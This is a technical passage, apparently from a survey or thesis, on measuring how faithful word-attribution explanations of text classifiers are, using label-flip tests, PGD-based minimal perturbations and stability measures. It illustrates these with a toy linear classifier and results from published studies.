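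Nguyen tested this measure on film reviews and on newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism, using a small neural network and a logistic regression. The logistic regression's weights give each word's exact contribution, so Nguyen could compare every explainer with the true ranking. With the true ranking, the label of a film review flipped after 4.5% of its words were removed on average, compared with 66% for a random ranking. With LIME's ranking, the figure was 17.5% when LIME used 500 variants of each text and 4.7% when it used 5,000. The label flipped after fewer removals when LIME's approximation was better, which is good evidence that the measure detects better rankings, at least on a linear model.

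The same experiment shows why the number is hard to interpret on its own. Flipping the label with the true ranking meant removing 16% of the words in the newsgroup posts, over three times the share in the film reviews, even though both explanations were exactly right. Nguyen suggests that a few strong words can settle the sentiment of a review, while the evidence for a topic is spread over more of the text.

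Nguyen also tested whether a lower switching point makes it easier for people to guess the classifier's label. Crowdworkers saw texts with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed the neural network's label, which was sometimes wrong. On the film reviews, they guessed better when the switching point was lower, even after Nguyen controlled for the classifier's confidence and whether its prediction was correct. The effect was moderate, and AOPC predicted their accuracy about as well. Even when the switching point is low, people can misjudge which label the highlighted words support. In one such newsgroup email, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail" and "seminary", which the classifier associated with Christianity, but most of the workers guessed atheism.

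### Erasing attention weights

Many people were reading a classifier's attention weights as an explanation of its output. An attention layer gives each word or sentence a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and uses the weights to combine these items into one representation of the text. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the items with the largest weights determined the label. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, because otherwise the combined representation would shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

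Serrano and Smith first erased only the item with the highest weight. In their main network, which sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews, the items were sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. The label flipped in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. They found this surprising with so few sentences per text, though they point out that a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

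They then erased items from the top of the attention ranking down until the label flipped. The number erased would ideally be compared with the size of the smallest set that flips the label, but finding that set means trying every subset, so they tried other rankings instead. If another ranking flips the label with fewer items, the items erased using the attention ranking cannot be the smallest set. Ranking by gradients required fewer items for more than half of the test texts in ten of the 16 networks that mix context into their word representations. Comparing rankings on the same texts and network avoids the problem of interpreting a single number.

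Some of the networks applied attention directly to words, often hundreds of them. Their labels flipped very late under every ranking, in some cases only after nearly all the words had been removed. Serrano and Smith doubt that anyone could use an explanation that long. The number of removals is easy to interpret only when it is small.

The flips come late partly because erasing a word's attention weight does not erase all of the word's information. A recurrent network reads the text in order and carries information from each word into the representations of others, so traces of "superb" remain in its neighbours' representations after its weight is erased. Flips came sooner in networks that mix only the nearest words into each representation, and much sooner in networks that mix in no context. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) similarly reports that, in the same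 test, flips came much earlier in LSTMs modified to make the words' representations less alike.

### Removing the words themselves

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, removed the words from the input, so no trace of them could remain in the network's representations of neighbouring words. They used the top-word flip test and the fraction to flip on five datasets and five kinds of network, including BERT. The table gives their averages for ordinary attention, with words ranked by attention weight times gradient. The last column is the fraction times the average text length, so it is approximate.

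| Texts | Average length in words | Top-word flip test | Fraction to flip | Words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20 | 24.1% | 0.33 | 7 |
| Tweets about drug side effects | 22 | 6.0% | 0.77 | 17 |
| News items | 34 | 5.2% | 0.46 | 16 |
| Full film reviews | 185 | 10.3% | 0.17 | 31 |
| Clinical notes | 2,180 | 4.3% | 0.10 | 220 |

The two measures rank the datasets very differently. The clinical notes have the best fraction but the worst result on the top-word flip test. A tenth of a clinical note is about 220 words, which is too long for a short explanation, while a third of a film-review sentence is about seven words. Dividing by length favors long texts, so it helps to report the number of words alongside the fraction.

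To improve attention, Chrysostomou and Aletras trained networks to scale each attention weight by a learned score for the word. With the simplest version, flipping the label on the clinical notes took 44 removals instead of 220. The flip rate in the top-word test rose only from 4.3% to 6.2% on the same notes. They concede that removing a single word is not always a realistic test of an explanation.

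Low flip rates also make the top-word test statistically weak. The test set had 1,369 clinical notes, so 4.3% is about 59 notes per network. All the other notes get a result of 0, whether their top word mattered a great deal or not at all.

### How far the text starts from the threshold

The toy classifier shows where much of this variation comes from. Its raw score is a sum, so removing words subtracts their attributions from it, and the label flips once the total removed exceeds the starting score $z$:

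$$a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_k > z(x)$$

The left side depends on the explanation. The right side is the text's distance from the threshold, and it includes the bias, which is not attributed to any word. Changing the bias therefore changes the flip measures without changing any attribution.

| Bias | Probability, full text | Without "superb" | Drop | Without "superb" and "moving" | Top-word flip | Fraction to flip |
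|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.870 | 0.475 | 0.395 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 | 0.891 | 0.525 | 0.366 | 0.289 | 0 | 0.4 |
| +0.6 | 0.957 | 0.750 | 0.207 | 0.525 | 0 | 1 |

Moving the bias from −0.4 to −0.6 changes the drop in probability only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.39. But it moves the top-word flip from the worst possible result to the best and halves the fraction to flip. The explanation is the same list of numbers in both cases, and it is correct in both.

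Nguyen's data suggest that this matters in practice. On the film reviews, the neural network's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the switching point for gradient explanations, so more confident predictions generally took more removals to flip. AOPC, which measures the drop in probability, does not remove the problem, since it had a correlation of −0.87 with confidence on the same texts. In the table, removing "superb" lowers the probability by only 0.207 when the bias is +0.6, although it lowers the raw score by 2 in every row. The weakness specific to flips is that they happen abruptly, while the drop in probability changes gradually.

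The jump matters less when two explainers are compared on the same classifier and texts, because both start equally far from the threshold. It can still hide differences between them. For example, when the bias is −0.4, an explainer that ranks "moving" first gets a fraction of 0.4, the same as the correct explanation. Removing whole words moves the classifier's score towards the threshold only in coarse steps, which is one reason to look instead for flips caused by small changes to embeddings.

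The number of labels also changes what a flip means. With two labels, the prediction flips when the original label's probability falls below 0.5. With five, that probability can fall from 0.9 to 0.4 without a flip, if the other four labels have 0.15 each. When a system chooses its next word from a whole vocabulary, almost any edit may change its choice. Serrano and Smith therefore consider flips too coarse for tasks such as translation.

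### Labels that never flip

In the last row of the table, no removal flips the label. Even if the experimenter keeps only "slow", the one word that counts against "positive", the raw score is 0.1 and the label is still "positive". Every possible explanation of this prediction, including the correct one, therefore gets a fraction of 1. The result shows that the classifier's label for this text does not depend on any of the words, but it can't be used to tell whether the explanation ranks them correctly.

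Removing words probably often fails to flip the label. A classifier assigns some label even to an empty text, and a text that starts with that label will have it again once all its words are removed. Its label can flip only partway through, if the remaining words happen to favour another label. In a two-label task with balanced classes, about half of the texts could start with the empty text's label.

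Researchers differ in how they handle texts whose label never flips. Zhou and Shah count them as 1, which makes them indistinguishable from texts that flip only when the last word is removed. Serrano and Smith leave out texts whose label never changed, even after they replaced the attention layer's whole output with zeros. The choice can greatly change the average. If 60 of 100 texts flip after a fifth of their words are removed and the other 40 never flip, the average is 0.2 without the 40 and 0.52 with them counted as 1.

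Counting texts that never flip as 1 also makes an average ambiguous. The 0.77 for the tweets in the earlier table could mean that a typical tweet's label flips after about three quarters of its words are removed. It could also mean that 70% of the tweets never flip and the rest flip after 23% of their words are removed. Reporting the share of texts that never flip would distinguish these cases and take no extra work. If each explainer's average instead excludes the texts it failed to flip, the averages no longer cover the same texts, and an explainer's average can improve because of its failures.

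### Words that repeat the same evidence

Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Any one of the three adjectives is enough to make the sentence positive. Suppose each adds 2 to the raw score, the other words add nothing and the bias is −1. The full sentence then scores 5. Removing "great" lowers the score to 3, and removing "superb" as well lowers it to 1. The label flips only when "beautiful" is also removed and the score falls to −1.

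The top-word flip test gives 0 whichever word an explanation ranks first, so an explanation that picks "great" scores the same as one that picks "this". Removing "great" lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.953, while removing "this" leaves it unchanged, so a score-difference measure can still separate the two explanations, but only slightly.

The fraction to flip handles redundancy better because it counts removals beyond the first word. If a ranking starts with the three adjectives, the label flips after 3 of the 7 words are removed, a fraction of 0.43, while a ranking that puts them last scores 1. But 0.43 is the best score any explanation of this sentence can get, and a classifier with plenty of evidence for its label will always score worse than one that relies on a single word. The true ranking of the newsgroup posts in Nguyen's experiment scored worse for the same reason.

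A test that removes one word also favours an explainer that does the same. Zhou and Shah prove that no explainer can beat occlusion on the top-word flip test, because occlusion gives the top rank to the word whose removal lowers the score most. Their argument is exact for two labels but can fail with three. Suppose the labels have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Removing one word changes them to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and removing another changes them to 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22. Occlusion ranks the first word higher because removing it lowers the original label's probability more, but only removing the second word flips the label.

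### Averaging flips over many cut-offs

Recent work often combines label flips with the design of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Sun does this in the 2026 thesis, in a chapter that first appeared as a 2025 paper with Atanasova and Augenstein. For each cut-off $k$, the experimenter records only whether the label changes when the top $k$ words go, and whether it survives when only those words remain. With $K$ cut-offs, the scores for one text are in essence

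$$\text{comp}_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[g(x_{-S_k}) \neq g(x)\right] \qquad \text{suff}_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[g(x_{S_k}) = g(x)\right]$$

Higher is better for both measures. This reverses the usual direction of sufficiency, so the scores are easy to misread beside those from ERASER. Sun also replaces words with the model's mask symbol instead of deleting them. The thesis compares explanations made of single words with those made of pairs of words or phrases, and adjusts the cut-offs to remove the same number of words for each kind.

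Huang and Chan use a similar average for language models that generate text. They remove 5% of the tokens at a time, record how often the label has flipped after each of 20 steps, and take the area under the resulting curve.

These averages are closely related to the fraction to flip. If the label flips at step $m$ and stays flipped, and the cut-offs run from 1 to $n$, then $n - m + 1$ of the $n$ cut-offs count as flips. The flip-based comprehensiveness is therefore

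$$\frac{n-m+1}{n} = 1 - \frac{m}{n} + \frac{1}{n}$$

which is one minus the fraction to flip, plus a small correction. For the toy review with a bias of −0.4, the label flips at the second of five steps, and the score is 0.8.

The average improves on the fraction to flip in some ways. It needs no special rule for a label that never flips, because the sum is then 0. It also changes when a label flips back. With a bias of +0.4, removing "moving" turns the toy label negative, and removing "slow" at the last step turns it positive again. The fraction to flip is still 0.4, but the average falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The sufficiency score is a larger gain, because the older flip measures have no counterpart to it. In the original toy review, "superb" alone is enough to keep the label "positive", even though removing only that word doesn't change the label.

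The average does not reflect the size of each change in probability. Ranking "moving" ahead of "superb" in the original toy review lowers ordinary comprehensiveness slightly, but the flip-based version stays at 0.8 because the label still flips at the second step. Flip-based sufficiency stays at a perfect 1 because "moving" alone also keeps the label positive, although the probability of that label is 0.646, compared with 0.832 for "superb" alone.

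Averaging over cut-offs doesn't remove the dependence on the threshold either. With a bias of +0.6, every ranking of the five words gets a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. Huang and Chan acknowledge a related limit in their own test. An explainer that measures how much the probability changes when a token is removed should in theory do best on a test that measures the same change, but it may lose this advantage when the test counts only flips. The ordinary versions keep more of the evidence for someone who can see the probabilities. The flip-based versions make most sense when the classifier returns only a label, or when its users will act only on the label.

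## Finding the smallest change that flips the label

In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) proposed slightly changing the values of the features that an explanation marks as important, rather than removing them, and measuring how large the change must be before the label flips. Most of their experiments used images, and Yin and colleagues developed the idea for text. If the marked words drive the prediction, a small change to their embeddings should be enough to flip the label.

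### Why nudge a word instead of removing it

Hsieh and colleagues object that removing a feature requires choosing what to put in its place. A network needs a number in every position, so experimenters use a reference value, such as black for a pixel or zeros for an embedding. A feature that already has the reference value doesn't change when they "remove" it, however important it is. For example, if the reference value is black, "removing" the pixels of a black dog leaves the picture unchanged.

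The choice of reference value matters for text too. Hsieh and colleagues trained a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions, to sort questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics. They scored several explainers by the classifier's output when only the top-ranked words were present. SHAP and integrated gradients, which both used zeros as their own baseline, scored best when zeros replaced the other words (8.63 and 6.31). When random vectors replaced them, both explainers scored worse than a random ranking (0.07 and 0.06, against 0.10). Making small changes to the marked words instead requires no reference value.

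Yin and colleagues add that removing a word breaks its links to its neighbours. In one of their sentences, "not" and "hold" together make the text negative. Comprehensiveness ranks "hold" as less important than "will", while the nudging measure scores both "not" and "hold" as important. This is a single hand-picked sentence, but the problem is real, since most negations work this way.

### The formula, and a case with an exact answer

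Write $e(x)$ for the $n \times d$ matrix of embeddings, $S$ for the set of marked words, and $g$ for the predicted label. The minimal flipping perturbation is

$$\epsilon_S = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_F \quad \text{such that} \quad g(e(x)+\delta) \neq g(e(x)) \quad \text{and} \quad \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \notin S$$

Here $\delta$ is a matrix of changes, one row per word, and the second condition keeps the unmarked words fixed. The Frobenius norm $\|\delta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\delta$, and lower values are better.

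For a linear classifier there is an exact solution. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, show that the shortest route to the threshold has a length equal to the raw score divided by the length of the weight vector. If only the words in $S$ may change, only their weights count:

$$\epsilon_S = \frac{z(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} w_i^2}}$$

The toy review has a raw score of 2.1, which gives these distances:

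| Words nudged | Length of their weight vector | Distance to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 2 | 1.05 |
| moving | 1 | 2.1 |
| slow | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| film | 0 | infinite |
| superb, moving | 2.24 | 0.94 |

In the last row, the smallest change lowers "superb" by 0.84 and "moving" by 0.42, in proportion to their weights. At these distances the score is exactly 0, and the label flips just beyond them.

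The distance changes gradually as the bias changes. Moving the bias from −0.4 to −0.6 changes the top-word flip for "superb" from 0 to 1, but lowers the distance only from 1.05 to 0.95. With a bias of +0.6, every ranking has the same fraction to flip, but the distance is 1.55 for "superb" and 3.1 for "moving", so it still separates a good ranking from a bad one. However, the distance depends on how far the text starts from the threshold, because the raw score is in the numerator.

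### How the search works

Computing the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks. Hsieh and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for finding small input changes that fool a classifier. PGD looks for a flip within a fixed radius $r$ of the original embeddings:

1. Compute the gradient of the original label's score with respect to the embeddings.
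2. Take a step in the direction that lowers the score, and set the change to zero for every unmarked word.
3. If the total change is now longer than $r$, shrink it back to length $r$. This is the projection.
4. Repeat, for 100 steps in both studies, and check whether the label has flipped.

A binary search then finds the smallest radius at which PGD flips the label, trying a smaller radius after each flip and a larger one after each failure. For "superb" in the toy review, a radius of 2 produces a flip and a radius of 1 does not. The search then tries 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and 1.0625, which all produce flips, so the smallest radius is between 1 and 1.0625. This takes far more computation than occlusion. With ten radii and five set sizes, one ranking of one text takes up to 5,000 gradient computations.

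*AttackBench* (2024) explains why finding the smallest change that flips the label is harder than running ordinary PGD. An attack with a fixed budget only has to lower the score as far as it can within the radius, which gradient descent can do directly. An attack that minimises the size of the change has to treat the flip as a constraint, which gives it no gradient to follow because a label either changes or stays the same.

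The search gives an upper bound on the smallest change that flips the label. Any flip it finds is real, so the true minimum is at most that large. But if 100 steps find no flip within a radius, one may still exist in a direction the search did not try. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) states that each current gradient-based search gives only an upper bound.

The overstatement can be large. On two large image networks, DeepFool found changes 13 and 25 times smaller than those of an older one-step method. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) found smaller changes on 12 robust models by adjusting the settings of an existing search, including its step size. Overstating every distance by the same factor would not change the order of the explainers, but an uneven error can. For example, if the true distances are 1.0 for one explainer's words and 1.2 for another's, and the search returns 1.5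 and 1.2, the order of the two explainers is reversed.

Verification methods give a lower bound on the minimum by proving that no change under a certain size can flip the label. Hsieh and colleagues chose not to use them because they were slow and often gave much looser estimates. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) uses these guaranteed bounds to rank words, after dividing each bound by the length of the word's embedding. Yin's formula doesn't make this adjustment, so it treats a change of a given length the same whether the word's embedding is long or short. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) looks for the exact minimum instead of a bound. Yin and colleagues could not apply their own explainer based on guaranteed bounds to BERT, because the methods of the time did not scale to a network that deep. For large models, an upper bound is probably the best anyone can get.

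### From one set of words to a ranking

As with comprehensiveness, the experimenter repeats the measurement for several numbers of top-ranked words. Hsieh and colleagues plot the distance $y$ against the set size $x$ and take the area under the curve, joining neighbouring points by straight lines:

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{y_i + y_{i-1}}{2}\,(x_i - x_{i-1})$$

A lower area is better. Yin and colleagues use sets of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the tokens. For the correct ranking of the toy review, the distances for one to five words are 1.05, 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.92, and the area is 3.80. A ranking that starts with "film" has an infinite area. In practice, the search stops at a maximum radius, so the software must record a ceiling value when it finds no flip, and the choice of that value affects the average.

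Hsieh and colleagues also propose a companion test that keeps the marked words fixed and nudges all the others. Here the smallest change that flips the label should be large, because a good explanation should leave only unimportant words to nudge. In the toy review, flipping the label with the other four words takes a change of 1.88 if the explanation marks "superb", but only 0.92 if it marks "film". The two tests are related roughly as comprehensiveness and sufficiency are.

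On a linear classifier the companion test adds nothing for a given set of words, because the squared weights inside and outside the set have a fixed total:

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_S^2} + \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\bar S}^2} = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{z(x)^2}$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of unmarked words. One distance therefore determines the other. The companion test is informative only when the classifier is nonlinear, as real ones are.

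On the Yahoo! questions, Hsieh and colleagues' main test separated the explainers much more widely than the companion test did. A random ranking scored 7.64 on the main test, compared with 4.04 for occlusion and 2.91 for the plain gradient. On the companion test, the same three scored 1.71, 1.74 and 1.97. The companion scores were probably so close because Hsieh and colleagues marked at most five words per text, which left many other words for the search to change.

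*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) uses the idea of the companion test to build an explainer. The explainer looks for a set of words that guarantees the label, meaning that no change within a chosen bound to the embeddings of all the other words can flip it. Unlike a failed search for a flip, this guarantee rules out any flip within the bound, but it doesn't cover larger changes.

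### Words that count against the label

In the toy review, the minimal flipping perturbation ranks "slow" third, ahead of "film" and "ending", while comprehensiveness ranks it last. "Slow" counts against the label, so the perturbation helps flip the label by raising the word's value by 4.2, from 1 to 5.2, as if the reviewer had written it about five times.

The two measures therefore disagree about which ranking is better. The areas below cover one to five words.

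| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Area under the distance curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| superb, moving, film, ending, slow | 0.44 | 3.80 |
| superb, moving, slow, film, ending | 0.41 | 3.76 |
| moving, superb, film, ending, slow | 0.41 | 4.33 |

The first ranking orders the words by their true signed contributions, and it scores better on comprehensiveness. The second orders them by the sizes of those contributions, which is the ranking the plain gradient method gives, and it scores better on the distance. To use the distance fairly, an evaluator should therefore rank the words by the absolute values of their attributions. Otherwise occlusion and integrated gradients score worse than the plain gradient on a linear model, even though their attributions there are exactly right.

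Yin and colleagues regard the difference as an advantage. In their example, BERT classifies a text containing the verb "hate" as positive. Removing "hate" hardly affects the prediction, but changing it to a more negative verb might flip the label. Hsieh and colleagues make the same point with a handwritten 7. The black area at its upper left helps the network recognise a 7, because a white stroke there would turn it into a 9.

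Whether such words belong in an explanation depends on the question it is meant to answer. It should include "slow" if the reader wants to know what could most easily overturn the decision, but highlighting "slow" in the same colour as "superb" would mislead a reader who asks why the review counted as positive.

Hsieh and colleagues also adapt the measure to the question "why this label and not that one?" The search must then change the prediction to a chosen label $t$, rather than to any different label. This is useful for classifiers with many labels, because the words that separate "sport" from "health" may differ from those that separate "sport" from "business".

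### Explainers built from the same search

PGD can also produce explanations. Yin and colleagues run it on all the words of a text at once, within a fixed radius, and look at how far each embedding has moved. Write $e_i$ for the original embedding of word $i$ and $e_i^{(t)}$ for its position after $t$ steps. Their two explainers are

$$\text{VaPGD: } a_i = \left\|e_i^{(t)} - e_i\right\|_2 \qquad\qquad \text{PGDInp: } a_i = \left(e_i - e_i^{(t)}\right)^{\top} e_i$$

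VaPGD bases a word's attribution on how far the word moved. PGDInp also uses the direction, so its attributions can be negative. With a single step, VaPGD reduces to the plain gradient method and PGDInp reduces to gradient times input, which multiplies each embedding by its gradient. The label does not have to flip during the search.

Taking many steps helps when the gradient at the original text is close to zero. On the text "A very funny movie.", gradient times input gave every word nearly the same attribution, with a comprehensiveness of 0.33. PGDInp clearly ranked "funny" first and reached 0.90.

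An explainer built from PGD may have an advantage on a measure that uses PGD. Hsieh and colleagues designed their own explainer, Greedy-AS, to optimise the measure, and they admit that its top scores are no surprise. Greedy-AS builds up the set of important features step by step, choosing those that shorten the distance most on average when they join random groups of the others. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, conclude that the measure biases comparisons. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) shows a similar advantage for another explainer, proving that its rankings are optimal on the measure once they include enough features.

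The bias extends beyond explainers that use PGD. In the linear formula, the distance for a given number of words is shortest when those words have the largest weights, so no explainer can beat the plain gradient on a linear model. Networks are often nearly linear within a small radius, which would give every gradient-based explainer an advantage there. Hsieh and colleagues were struck by how well the plain gradient did and suggest that it benefits from having no reference value, but the linear formula offers a simpler explanation. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* raises the same concern, that attacks using gradients may make comparisons with LIME and SHAP unfair.

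In reply, Hsieh and colleagues tested Greedy-AS on measures that it does not optimise. On the Yahoo! questions, it had the best removal score when random vectors replaced the words (1.56, where lower is better), but when zeros replaced them it scored 4.60 and SHAP scored 1.52. They also asked 30 people to mark the important words in 30 sentences. Greedy-AS agreed with them best overall, but this is evidence only of plausibility. The measure is still useful despite its bias, since occlusion has the same kind of advantage on the top-word flip test. But when a gradient-based explainer scores best, the result needs support from a measure with a different bias.

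### Does the distance reflect how much each word matters?

Yin and colleagues tested whether the measure responds to the relative importance of the marked words. They took 50 film-review sentences and the four top-ranked words in each, and replaced these one at a time with random other words from the sentence, starting with the least important. If $M(S_i)$ is the score after $i$ replacements, the share of the total change is

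$$f(i) = \frac{|M(S_0) - M(S_i)|}{|M(S_0) - M(S_4)|}$$

A good measure was expected to give a curve that rises faster and faster, because each replacement removes a more important word than the last. The minimal flipping perturbation gave such a curve, but comprehensiveness rose almost in a straight line, as if the four replaced words mattered equally.

The accelerating shape of the curve alone cannot show that the measure detects differences in importance, because the formula for a linear classifier produces such a curve even when the four words are equally important. Suppose each word has a weight of 1 and each random replacement a weight of 0.5. The distances are then proportional to $1/\sqrt{4}$, $1/\sqrt{3.25}$, $1/\sqrt{2.5}$, $1/\sqrt{1.75}$ and $1/\sqrt{1}$, and $f$ takes the values 0, 0.11, 0.26, 0.51 and 1. Yin and colleagues also used LIME's words for comprehensiveness and VaPGD's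 for the distance, so the curves differ in the explainer as well as the measure.

Yin and colleagues' experiment on dependency parsing gives better evidence. A dependency parser links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", the parser must decide whether "with" belongs to "saw" or to "cat", and the noun "telescope" helps settle it. They collected 100 sentences with this ambiguity and measured how similar the whole parse was before and after each test. For the four explainers they report, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.82 under removal and 0.95 or 0.96 under nudging.

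The nudges changed the decision about "with" while leaving most of the sentence's structure intact, as the argument against removal requires. The comparison somewhat favours nudging, because the nudging test stops at the smallest change that works, while removal always takes out the whole word.

The parser also allows a rough check of the explainers. Yin and colleagues treat the noun that settles the ambiguity as a stand-in for the true reason, and find that the plain gradient and VaPGD tend to rank it near the top. These two explainers also had the shortest distances on the parser, at 3.37 and 3.36, compared with 4.53 for LIME and 4.67 for occlusion. LIME and occlusion scored best on comprehensiveness. The match between the noun rankings and the distances supports the distance measure a little, if the parser uses the noun. The parser might instead have learned that "with" usually attaches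 to certain verbs.

### Embeddings that match no word

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), which uses nudged embeddings to train classifiers, acknowledges that a nudged embedding "does not map to any word". In the toy classifier, flipping the label through "superb" means lowering its value from 1 to −0.05, which no text can produce because a word's value is 0 when it is absent. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects more generally that nothing guarantees that perturbed inputs, including those of Hsieh and colleagues, resemble the model's training data.

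Yin and colleagues can answer that a small nudge keeps the sentence closer to normal than a deletion does, and the parsing result supports them. But even a small nudge is not always harmless, because PGD searches for the direction in which the network is most vulnerable, and that direction may depend on a quirk that no real text would trigger. A short distance then shows that the network is fragile at those words, but those words may not be the reason for the label.

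One remedy is to restrict the direction of the nudge. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) allows movement only towards the embeddings of existing words, so that people can interpret each nudge as a step towards substituting one word for another. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, limit the directions to nearby words and discard the smallest nudges, so that only a few words change. Both methods were meant for training classifiers or generating adversarial texts, but an evaluator could add the same restrictions to the distance measure. Even with these restrictions, the nudged embedding may not reach that of a real word.

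The measure also requires access to the model's internals, because PGD needs gradients. Hsieh and colleagues point out that some attacks use only the predicted label. These attacks allow the measure to be used on models without gradients, such as decision trees, but not on a commercial text classifier, because its interface accepts words and not altered embeddings.

Replacing words with other words solves both problems. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* describes a search that needs only the classifier's output. The search first ranks the words by how much removing each one affects the prediction. It then tries up to 50 replacements with similar meanings for each word in turn, keeps the one that changes the prediction most, and stops when the label flips. A second version misspells words, and a third changes names, places and numbers. The paper uses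 the resulting texts to compare explanations before and after the flip, but an evaluator could restrict the same search to the marked words and count the replacements.

The number of replaced words changes in coarse steps, which the distance measure avoids. It also depends on the list of replacements, and the search can miss the smallest change because four words with 50 candidates each allow over six million combinations. For someone who can run the model, it seems best to report the distance and then check whether real substitutions of the same words also flip the label.

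## Checking whether the explanation itself stays the same

Suppose a classifier flags an employee's record for review, and correcting a typo in the record leaves the label unchanged but moves the highlighting to a different word. An auditor who asks why the record was flagged then has two reasons for one decision and no basis for choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues, who work at the business software company Workday, report that this happened in HR triage and financial compliance screening. Auditors objected to the explanations because correcting a typo had changed the stated reason for a risk flag. The paper gives no further details of the case.

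Tests that remove or slightly change the marked words would probably miss this problem, because they use only one version of a text at a time. Stability tests compare the explanations of two versions that the classifier treats alike. These tests differ mainly in which edits they allow and how they score the difference between the explanations. A low stability score can result from the explainer or the classifier, and the score alone does not show which.

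### Change in the explanation relative to change in the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure based on Lipschitz continuity, a mathematical limit on how fast a function can change. Write $a(x)$ for the list of attributions of an input $x$, and $N(x)$ for a small neighbourhood around it. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

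$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\|a(x) - a(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

A lower value means a more robust explanation. The measure is local because nobody expects two very different inputs to have the same explanation. Most explainers are not end-to-end differentiable, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for the largest ratio with Bayesian optimisation, which needs only the explainer's output at chosen points. They estimated it for 100 test points on several standard datasets and concluded that most explainers of the time were not robust.

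They interpret the estimates only relative to each other, because what counts as a reasonable value depends on the application. Even relative comparisons need care. If each word's value in the toy classifier can vary slightly around 1, occlusion and the plain gradient method get different estimates. Occlusion gives "superb" its weight times its value, so raising the value by 0.1 raises the attribution by 0.2, and the estimate is 2. The plain gradient method gives the size of the weight, which does not depend on the value, so its estimate is 0. Both explainers describe the classifier correctly, and their estimates differ only because they measure different things. Multiplying all of occlusion's attributions by 10 would also raise its estimate to 20, so the attributions need a common scale before the estimates are compared.

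Max-sensitivity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), an early version of Yeh and colleagues' paper, also describes, leaves out the division. It is the largest change in the explanation within a radius $r$:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|a(x') - a(x)\|$$

The Lipschitz estimate can be infinite, which explains this choice. Many networks use the ReLU function, which outputs 0 for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so its gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. For two inputs 0.01 apart on either side of the jump, the change in gradient divided by the distance between them is 100. At 0.001 apart, it is 1,000. Max-sensitivity is 1 in both cases. It stays finite as long as the attributions are bounded, and an experimenter can estimate it by trying random points within the radius.

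Averaging an explanation over many noisy copies of the input makes it more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves this for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, and for a variant of LIME. For both, the explanation's Lipschitz constant is at most the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the noise halves this bound, but the explanation then describes a wider neighbourhood instead of the text itself. Sarpong and Commey point out that smoothing need not make an explanation less faithful on average over that neighbourhood, although it may fit the original input less well. In the early version of their paper, Yeh and colleagues warn that an explainer may need some sensitivity because the model is sensitive, and that removing it could push explanations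 towards a constant one, which is stable but useless.

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied max-sensitivity and its average-case version to 13 explainers and four fine-tuned transformer models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on tasks such as classifying business documents. The two versions ranked the explainers similarly, and explainers based on attention were clearly the most stable. Both versions used random perturbations, so their agreement is weak evidence about edits chosen to cause the most damage.

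### Replacing words with synonyms

Noise in an embedding usually corresponds to no edit that a user could make. *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021) states that the Lipschitz measure extends easily to discrete inputs, but with text this is only partly true, because the formula needs a distance between "film" and "movie". Yin and colleagues avoid the distance by limiting the edits instead. A permitted edit replaces at most $k$ words with synonyms and changes the probability of the predicted label by at most $\tau$. Among the permitted versions $\tilde{x}$, they look for the one whose ranking of the words, $m(\tilde{x})$, differs most from the original ranking $m(x)$:

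$$\tilde{x}^* = \arg\max_{\tilde{x}} \mathcal{D}\left(m(x), m(\tilde{x})\right) \quad \text{such that} \quad |s_y(x) - s_y(\tilde{x})| \le \tau \;\text{ and }\; \|x - \tilde{x}\|_0 \le k$$

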